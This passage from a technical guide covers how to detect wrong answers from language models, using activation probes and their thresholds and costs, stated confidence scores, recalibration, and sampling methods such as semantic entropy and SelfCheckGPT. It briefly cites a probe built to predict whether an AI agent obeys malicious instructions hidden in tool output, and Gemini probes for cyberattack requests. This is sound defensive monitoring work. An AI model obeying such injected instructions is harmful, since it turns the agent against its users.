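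Setting the threshold at the highest score among correct answers is very cautious, and it will miss wrong answers with middling scores. With more labels, you can lower the threshold and accept a few false alarms. The table shows how many false alarms Gao could accept with each sample.

| Correct answers available | False alarms allowed, 5% limit | False alarms allowed, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | cannot certify | cannot certify |
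| 69 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 372 | 11 | 27 |

If the model is right 80% of the time, you need to label about 465 answers to get 372 correct ones. You can use the other 93 or so, which are wrong, to estimate how many errors the probe catches at that threshold. You can't infer this from the false-alarm limit alone. In one of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%.

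The calculation assumes that the labelled answers resemble the answers the probe will be used on and are independent, so ten answers to the same question should not be counted as ten separate examples. If you run the probe on each sentence of a ten-sentence answer, a 5% false-alarm rate per sentence can mean a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in the answer, so it is better to count alarms per answer.

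Gao also showed that a probe can exceed its false alarm limit when new cases differ from those used to set its threshold. The probe Gao tested was meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Gao set the threshold on 100 harmless cases, with a 10% limit on false alarms. On new tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the new cases had come from the same population, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

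An operator can also choose the threshold by weighting each kind of mistake by how serious it is, though this gives no guarantee. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of labelled requests.

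### Connecting the probe to the serving software

The serving software has to output the hidden state from the chosen layer and token while it handles the request, and match each hidden state to its request. If an alarm is supposed to block the answer, the software also has to wait for the probe's score.

Reading hidden states adds almost no delay to running the model. Gao copied the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B during a forward pass and measured no added delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together. A forward pass for one request took about 26 milliseconds. The copied data took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on text length. A probe that reads a single token needs only a few kilobytes of this.

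These figures exclude the probe's own calculation, but that is a single weighted sum. Rathmayr and colleagues measured it at under half a millisecond.

Ruan and colleagues describe a built-in option for saving activations in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. It writes the activations to shared storage and requires the operator to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that one of them does not delay other users' answers. Turning it off may make some users wait longer, but the paper does not measure by how much. A host with heavy traffic should measure the delay before choosing between the built-in option and custom code like Gao's.

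### When a probe pays for itself

Suppose you train a probe on 5,000 answers. The model generates each answer once, and a judge model checks each one for about the same cost, so the training data costs roughly as much as generating 10,000 answers. Checking a new answer with ten more samples costs ten times as much as generating it. If the probe replaces that check, the savings cover the cost of the training data after about 1,000 queries.

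Ruan and colleagues give a general formula for the number of uses needed to break even:

N = C_data / (s · C − C_mon).

C_data is the one-time cost of collecting data and training. C is the cost of each use without the probe, s is the share of that cost that the probe saves, and C_mon is the cost of running the probe each time. In the example, C_data is 10,000, C is 10, s is 1 and C_mon is close to zero. If the saving s · C is no larger than C_mon, the probe never saves enough to cover C_data.

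The labelling method makes a large difference. The table's figures are based on three assumptions: there are 5,000 training questions, each judgement takes as much compute as generating one answer, and the alternative is a ten-sample check. They leave out the small amount of compute needed to group samples for semantic entropy.

| Labels for each question | One-time cost in answer-equivalents | Queries needed to break even |
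|---|---|---|
| one answer, judged once | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| one answer plus ten samples for semantic entropy | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| ten answers, each judged | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 answers, each judged | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A large service may handle 100,000 queries in a few days, while a team with 200 queries a month would take five months to reach 1,000. If you would otherwise ask the model to state its confidence, at perhaps 0.2 answer-equivalents, the cheapest probe would need 50,000 queries to break even. The calculation also assumes that a probe and repeated sampling work equally well, although repeated sampling often detects more errors. You may also have to pay for labels again whenever your questions or your model change.

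### New topics

A probe can do very badly on questions unlike those in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems. Its Brier score was 0.036 on new problems of the same kind. On trivia it was 0.292, slightly worse than the 0.275 expected from random numbers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it was 0.604.

The likely reason is that the model solved 93% of the maths problems, so the probe learned to predict success, but the model answered only 2% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The probe trained on trivia did much better on SimpleQA, with a Brier score of 0.040. Trivia and SimpleQA both test factual knowledge, and probes generally transferred better between question sets of the same kind.

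Combining training sets helps with the topics they cover. A probe trained on both trivia and maths scored 0.115 and 0.037 on those two sets (lower is better), almost as good as the specialised probes. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, it scored 0.130, worse than the probes trained on trivia alone (0.121) or maths alone (0.114). It is therefore safer to label some answers from every kind of question you expect, and to treat answers on other topics as unchecked. When the topic changes, the ranking of answers can change less than their probabilities, so a few hundred new labels may be enough to reset the threshold.

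### Long inputs

The best evidence on long inputs comes from Google, which has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks, so their accuracy doesn't show how well probes detect wrong answers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each request. The probes can pass uncertain cases on to such a model.

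Their simplest probe scored each token and averaged the scores over the whole input. It missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, some with close to a million tokens. It missed so many attacks in long inputs because of the averaging. For example, if an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

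Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem, but a long input then gives a probe many chances to produce a high score by accident. The table shows how Kramár and colleagues' probes performed at their chosen thresholds.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
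| Learned weighting of tokens, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighting of tokens, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the training hardware's memory. The probe that used ten-token windows did almost as well when trained only on short inputs.

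An error probe that reads only the last token of an answer does not average over the prompt, so this problem should affect it less. It can still fail if all of its training prompts were short. A host who plans to give the model long documents should include some in the labelled data and measure false alarms on long and short inputs separately.

### Model updates

A probe is trained on the hidden states of one version of a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well probes work when the model is changed but the probe isn't retrained. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, mostly preserved the probes' performance, but fine-tuning often reduced it. Probes that detect private information declined most, while probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request were fairly stable.

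*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that small fine-tuning updates that taught Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 8 to 10 points. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

A change in numerical precision can still reduce a probe's performance. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on hidden states in a 16-bit format and once accidentally ran them at a different precision, and the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. The safest policy is to use the same precision for training and serving, and to test the probe after any change to the model.

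Duan recommends testing probes again after every fine-tuning update, and first trying a repair that needs no new labels. Checking the threshold takes less work than retraining. A few hundred newly labelled answers are enough to show whether false alarms have increased and whether the probe still catches errors. If the probe no longer catches them, you have to label a new training set.

### Probing an open model when the answering model is closed

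Customers of a closed API can run the finished answer through an open model and probe that model instead. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for answers based on supplied documents. Their reader model processes the documents, question and answer in one forward pass, without generating text. The probe averages the reader's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates the probability that the documents fail to support some part of the answer.

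The probe was trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a public data set in which people marked the unsupported passages. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 2,700 test responses, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter reader and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Each check took 60 milliseconds with the small reader and 198 with the large one. Asking the same readers directly whether an answer was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, so reading the hidden states was worth the extra work.

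In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) also found that the reader's size matters little. They tested seven readers with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, using eighteen kinds of features drawn mainly from the readers' internal computations. On RAGTruth, the AUROC ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. A small reader on modest hardware may therefore be enough.

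A reader probe also does not require the vendor to keep its model unchanged, because the reader stays the same. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that the AUROC falls by about 0.02 on responses from a model not included in the training data. This helps customers whose vendor often replaces its models, but the test covered only models from 2023 and earlier, and newer models may make different kinds of mistakes.

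Low error rates are a bigger problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes' F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector, was between 0.74 and 0.76 across all responses. It fell to about 0.40 for the two models that made unsupported statements in only about 10% of their responses. The best closed models probably have similarly low error rates, so their customers should choose a threshold using labelled answers from the model they use.

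Long documents also cause trouble for probes. Singh and colleagues cut source documents to 1,200 characters in training, then tested on documents averaging about 3,000 characters. In testing, some feature values that had pointed to an error now pointed to a correct answer, and the probes did worse than a detector that uses only text. When inputs were longer than 4,096 tokens, Rathmayr and colleagues removed text from the end, where the answer is. It is better to shorten the document first, so that the probe still gets the whole answer.

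Both methods give the reader a document to compare with the answer. When a closed model answers from memory, there is no such document, and the reader can use only what it learned in training. A small open model has probably learned less than the closed model it is checking, and the answer's text does not show whether the closed model was nearly certain or guessing. Customers then have to get the signal from the closed model itself, by asking for its confidence or sampling several answers.

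## Asking the model how confident it is

Any customer who can send text to a model can ask it how likely its answer is to be correct. The score depends on whether they ask in the same reply or in a second call, whether they ask before or after the answer, which scale they use, and how much they let the model reason first.

### In the same reply or in a second call

The cheapest option is to ask for the answer and the confidence together:

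> Answer the question. Then estimate the probability that your answer is right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Reply in JSON with the keys "answer" and "probability".

Asking the model how confident it is adds roughly ten output tokens and almost no delay. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar prompt to test 15 closed models.

Asking for a whole number helps. Without that instruction, about 8% of replies in pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) contained a range such as "85–90" or a non-integer. Some replies contain no usable answer. GPT-5 Nano gave none on 18.7% of the ConfidenceBench questions, mostly when the question asked for words from a well-known book. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted such replies as random guesses, because dropping them would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

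The second option is to send the finished answer back in a new call:

> Question: Who was the third president of the United States? Proposed answer: James Monroe. How likely is the proposed answer to be correct? Reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100.

If a follow-up prompt asks for the score, the model has to read the question and answer again, and the user waits for another reply. The newest closed models also reason before they write the number, which can take far more tokens than the number itself. The follow-up prompt in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) has the advantage that asking for a score cannot change an answer already given.

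A second call also lets you present the answer as someone else's, which may reduce overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that a model is more confident in an answer from its own earlier turn than in the same answer from the user. But presenting the answer this way does not make the model a good judge. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rate answers, and the scores barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

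### Before or after the answer

You can also ask for a score before the model answers:

> Do not answer the question below. Estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that you would answer it correctly. Reply with the number only.

*CALIBER* (2026) explains that a score the model gives before it reasons can depend only on the question, while a later score can also depend on the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two on nine question sets. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better.

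| Model and type of question | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

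Asking afterwards gave a higher AUROC in five of the six rows, but only Claude's gain on maths was much larger than the variation between runs. The calibration errors are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Kale chose the questions so that at least 35% of the answers were wrong.

Kale estimates that asking for a confidence score after the answer costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as asking before it, but the cost of asking afterward includes writing the answer. If the model will answer anyway, asking first adds a call and a delay. Asking first saves money only if a low score lets you skip the answer or send the question elsewhere.

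Asking a reasoning model for its confidence score before its answer in the same reply may make little difference. The hidden reasoning comes before any visible text, so the model may have already reached an answer when it writes the score.

### Numbers, labels, and true or false

Some prompts use words instead of numbers:

> How likely is the proposed answer to be correct? Reply with one label: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost certainly wrong.

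A label takes about as many tokens as a number, but you have to decide what probability each label stands for. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels and defines each one for the model, for example 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely". Labels may work poorly for small models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble giving stable scores, especially when choosing among phrases.

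The simplest form is a yes-or-no question:

> Is the proposed answer true or false? Reply with one word.

When a model is asked whether an answer is true or false, its reply can take only two values, so there is no threshold to adjust. Kadavath and colleagues solved this by reading the probability that the model gives to the token "True", a score known as P(True). A model will usually write "True" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.99, so the written reply loses a difference in confidence that the score keeps.

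Unlike verbalized confidence, P(True) needs logprobs, so it is not available on the newest closed models. You could approximate it by asking the true-or-false question ten times and counting the "true" replies, but this takes ten calls and gives scores only in steps of 10 points.

Where P(True) is available, it can be a good signal. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversations in which users ask again, agree or object, it was good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones and barely changed when the user agreed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also uses logprobs, calculating its percentage scores from the probability of every reply from 0% to 100%. It is therefore worth checking whether a published result for "verbalized" confidence used only text.

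Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities can also depend on the prompt used to compute those probabilities. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the prompt in which they read the probability of the answer's tokens. The AUROC of the token score was 0.57 after the question alone and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, between the two.

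Another option is to let the model decline to answer:

> Answer the question or write PASS. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 points, and a pass earns 0.

The prompt can tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and passing scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average. This is positive when p is above 2/3, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would pass when its chance of being right was below 67%. With a penalty of 9 points, it would pass below 90%. This method produces a decision to answer or pass instead of a confidence score, and it needs no second call to the model.

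### How much reasoning

Studies disagree on whether reasoning improves stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, though the scores varied by up to 0.016 between runs.

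*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets made models overconfident. It set the budgets through the prompt, from no visible reasoning to longer chains, and suggests that a model's stated confidence may partly reflect how fluent its reasoning was.

When a second call asks for just a confidence score, it makes sense to start at the lowest effort level and raise it only if higher effort makes the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

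### Scores bunched near 100

Models often give most of their answers one of a few high scores. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a 95, and 85% of those were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a 100, but only 79% of those were correct.

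A threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. On these figures, about 14% of Gemini's answers were wrong and had a score of 100, which is more than half of its errors. A threshold can flag any of them only by flagging every answer with that score.

Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but these figures show so many errors at the top score that the AUROC could not be higher than about 0.64. This inconsistency is a reason for some caution about their results, though other researchers have also found bunching. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

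Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which cut the calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. A scale from 60 to 100 made the scores less informative because the models stayed near the top of the range. Trying a 0–20 scale costs nothing, and counting how often each value appears in a few hundred replies will show whether it helped.

### Scores that collapse to two values

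A fixed format can also reduce the scores to two values. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, and had the model continue from there.

They then required a confidence score in a fixed format and counted how many scores fell in the bottom or top 5% of the scale, which on a scale from 0 to 10 means only 0 and 10. The scores clustered at these two extremes, and answers at the bottom were wrong about as often as answers at the top. The paper does not give the percentages. A probe on the same models detected the planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98, so the hidden states contained information that was missing from the confidence scores. However,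 the probe could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

The collapse also occurs outside small models and arithmetic. In ConfidenceBench, the closed model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave almost all of its answers a score either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and it had the worst Brier score of the 15 models. Users can detect the problem by comparing the error rates of the low-score and high-score groups. If the rates are about the same, the score is useless for detecting errors.

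### Scores that change with the form of the request

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether three ways of asking give the same ranking. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, for 15,000 answers in total. For each answer, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass under the scoring rule above.

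Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call the scores stable if the rank correlation between every pair of formats was at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The confidence scores were also bunched, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or above. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions that received those high scores. A model that was really 90% sure should never have passed, because the scoring rule favours answering when confidence is above 67%.

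Small changes in wording seem to matter less, at least for large models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, using two differently worded requests with the same scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This does not contradict the result from Ghosh and colleagues, who tested only small models and changed the type of answer as well as the wording. It is still safest to keep the prompt unchanged once you have set a threshold, and to check the threshold again after any change.

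### How well closed frontier models do

ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The table compares some of the models with a forecaster who always states the model's average accuracy. If that accuracy is a, the forecaster scores a(1 − a).

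| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

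The best models did much better than the constant forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Claude's confidence was more informative, because more of Gemini's score came from its accuracy. The stated confidence of the last three models was no better than the constant forecast. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

These results may overstate how well the models recognize their own errors. A quarter of the questions had answers that were impossible to know, and it is easier to give those a low confidence score than to spot a mistake on an ordinary question.

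Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, with three runs each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence score of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. On an easier test of reading charts, its average score was 97.9 and 97.1% of its answers were correct. So it looked well calibrated on the easier test, but its confidence did not fall on the harder one.

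Claude Fable 5's scores were better at identifying errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a score of at least 90, and 94.8% of those were correct. Flagging every answer with a score below 90 would have caught 8 of its 13 errors and raised 18 false alarms. The same rule would have caught none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the rule would have caught 14 of the 23 errors among Fable 5's scored answers and 4 of the 26 among GPT-5.6 Sol's.

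The sample is small. Sánchez also found that the grading software sometimes rejected correct answers written in a different form, so the real overconfidence is probably smaller than measured.

There is some evidence that newer models state their confidence more accurately. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether a source supports a text, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better calibrated than GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than the older Gemini 2.5 models. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so customers of those models should check how accurate the confidence scores are on their own questions.

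### Recalibrating the scores

Anyone can collect stated confidence without labels, but a score of 85 cannot be trusted to mean 85% until someone has compared the scores with labelled answers. Isotonic regression is a common way to correct them. It finds the probabilities that best fit the labels, with the condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose a model has given these eight answers:

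| Stated confidence | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The method works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence and write 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
2. Move from left to right. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average. The 0 at 70 is lower than the 1 at 60, so both become 0.5. The 0 at 80 is lower than 0.5, so all three become 0.33.
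3. After each merge, check the group to the left again. The 0 at 95 merges with the 1 at 90 to make 0.5. That is lower than the 1 at 85, so all three become 0.67.
4. Use the result as a lookup table. A new answer with a stated confidence of 90 gets a probability of 67%.

On these eight answers, the Brier score falls from 0.31 to 0.17. Part of this improvement comes from testing the method on the same answers it was fitted to. The probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends each depend on a single answer, which is far too few. If 80 of 100 labelled answers with the same score are correct, the true rate could be about 8 points higher or lower. With 400 answers, the margin is about 4 points.

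Recalibration cannot improve the ranking, because it never moves one answer above another. It can only change the gaps between scores or merge neighbouring scores into ties. In the example, the AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 only because the method merged scores that were in the wrong order in this sample, and a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. The same gain is unlikely on new answers. If a model writes 100 for two-thirds of its answers, recalibration can change the 100 to 79%, but it can't show which of those answers are wrong.

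Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence and compared it with agreement among ten sampled answers to each of 842 questions. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. Recalibrated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.033) than sampling agreement (0.068). But in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%, so it mostly reflected the average accuracy. The Brier score was 0.171 for recalibrated confidence, 0.147 for sampling agreement and 0.202 for always stating 28%.

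## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

Customers of closed APIs can measure sampling consistency as well as hosts can. But the extra answers cost money, and the method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

Most researchers use semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT. Semantic entropy suits short answers, while SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of a longer text against other texts the model wrote from the same prompt.

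### From ten answers to a score

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed Kuhn and colleagues' idea into a procedure whose settings several later studies have adopted:

1. Generate the answer you want to check at a temperature of 0.1, which usually produces the model's most probable answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.
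3. Take the samples one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing group. If two answers imply each other, put them in the same group. If an answer matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Compute the entropy of the group sizes.

Step 3 uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. This can be a small model trained for the task, such as DeBERTa, or a general language model with a suitable prompt. The input also has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with people's.

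Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The agreement for an answer in the largest group is 6/10 = 0.6. The semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Agreement depends on which answer the user received, while entropy is computed from all the sampled answers to the question. If the user received the answer from the group of three, its agreement is only 0.3, but the entropy is still 0.90. This matters most when the user received an unusual answer. If nine of ten samples agree with each other and only the tenth matches the user's answer, the entropy is a reassuring 0.33, but the agreement is 0.1. Entropy also depends on how the answers outside the largest group divide. With six of ten answers in the largest group, entropy is 0.67 if the other four agree with each other and 1.23 if all four differ.

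Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each group worked about as well as weighting them by token probabilities. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy score that ignored meaning and so treated different wordings as different answers.

### Counting the work

Drawing ten samples requires ten extra generations, plus comparisons to group the answers. The number of comparisons grows with the number of samples times the number of groups.

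In the example, grouping takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. It takes 12 if the six matching answers come first, because each one after the first needs only one comparison. Grouping would take nine comparisons if all ten answers agreed and 45 if they all differed. Each comparison can involve two entailment checks, one in each direction.

With a small entailment model, these checks take little compute compared with generating the answers. With a large language model, each check is another call. Merging identical answers first reduces the number of checks. It also prevents a mistake that Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, found in Farquhar and colleagues' code. The entailment model occasionally classified two identical strings as having different meanings, and the code put them in separate groups.

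### Checking each sentence with SelfCheckGPT

Grouping whole answers works badly for long texts, because two biographies of the same person can agree on most facts and differ on a few. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. It samples 20 more texts from the same prompt at temperature 1, then asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unusable reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 12 samples support a sentence, six do not and two replies are unusable, the score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.35.

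Manakul and colleagues tested this on 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected those sentences with an AUPRC of 0.934, compared with 0.730 for guessing. A version that needs less computation, because it uses an entailment model instead of prompts, scored 0.925.

A harder test excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and measured only the detection of sentences with major errors. The prompt version scored 0.532, the entailment version 0.452 and guessing 0.297.

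Manakul and colleagues suggest that the entailment version may be the most practical. Checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples takes 160 prompts, in addition to generating the samples, which are about 185 tokens each.

Samples can also leave out a fact without contradicting it. The prompt version checks only whether each sample supports the sentence, so a true detail that few samples mention gets a high risk score. Checking against a reliable reference text is better when you have one. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the prompt version's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

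### Splitting long answers into claims

A single sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, so Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into individual claims before measuring semantic entropy. Resampling each sentence does not work well, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The samples would then differ in which fact comes next, even if the model is consistent about each fact.

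Their method instead uses a language model to list the claims in the text and, for each claim, write six questions it could answer. The original model then answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. For each question, the method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

This multiplies the number of calls. The table shows the calls for a biography with seven claims, about the average in their test.

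| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| List the claims | 1 |
| Write the questions, in two prompts per claim | 14 |
| Answer 42 questions three times each | 126 |
| Total | 141 |

The answers are only a few words long, but the prompt for each one includes the biography up to that point. The total also leaves out the entailment checks.

In a small test, semantic entropy detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test used 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, and 45 of the claims were false. Farquhar and colleagues say most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

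*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation. It samples 25 full responses and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. It can reuse these responses for every claim in the answer, so a seven-claim answer needs 25 generations and 175 entailment checks.

However, the score is the entropy of these three groups, so it is 0 both when all 25 responses support a claim and when all 25 contradict it. The share of responses that support the claim is a safer score because it separates the two cases.

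### How many samples

With too few samples, a model can look certain about a question when it isn't. In the earlier temperature example, the model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Two samples agree 46% of the time, so nearly half of such questions would get an estimated entropy of 0. Five samples all agree 8% of the time, and ten almost never do.

Ciosek and colleagues measured how much this matters with three open models and four question sets. When they computed semantic entropy by counting, the average AUROC was 0.68 with two samples and 0.76 with five. Other studies found smaller gains at higher numbers:

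- In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which tests models on calling software functions, using 30 samples instead of ten raised the AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.03. Forty samples did no better.
- In *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, most of the improvement came between 5 and 15 to 20 samples.
- Manakul and colleagues used four samples instead of 20 in the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, and its correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

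Even ten samples can miss some of a model's possible answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a simple distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five possible meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 9%, so ten samples miss it about 40% of the time. Estimating entropy by counting how often each meaning appears in the samples therefore tends to give too low a value.

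Ten samples is a reasonable default for short answers, and five is a good choice when ten cost too much. You should set the threshold using the same number of samples.

Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples does not make scores comparable across sample counts, although *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses it for that purpose. It puts every score between 0 and 1, but 10 samples in groups of 6, 3 and 1 score 0.39, while 20 samples in the same proportions (12, 6 and 2) score 0.30. A threshold of 0.35 would flag only the question with 10 samples.

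### What temperature

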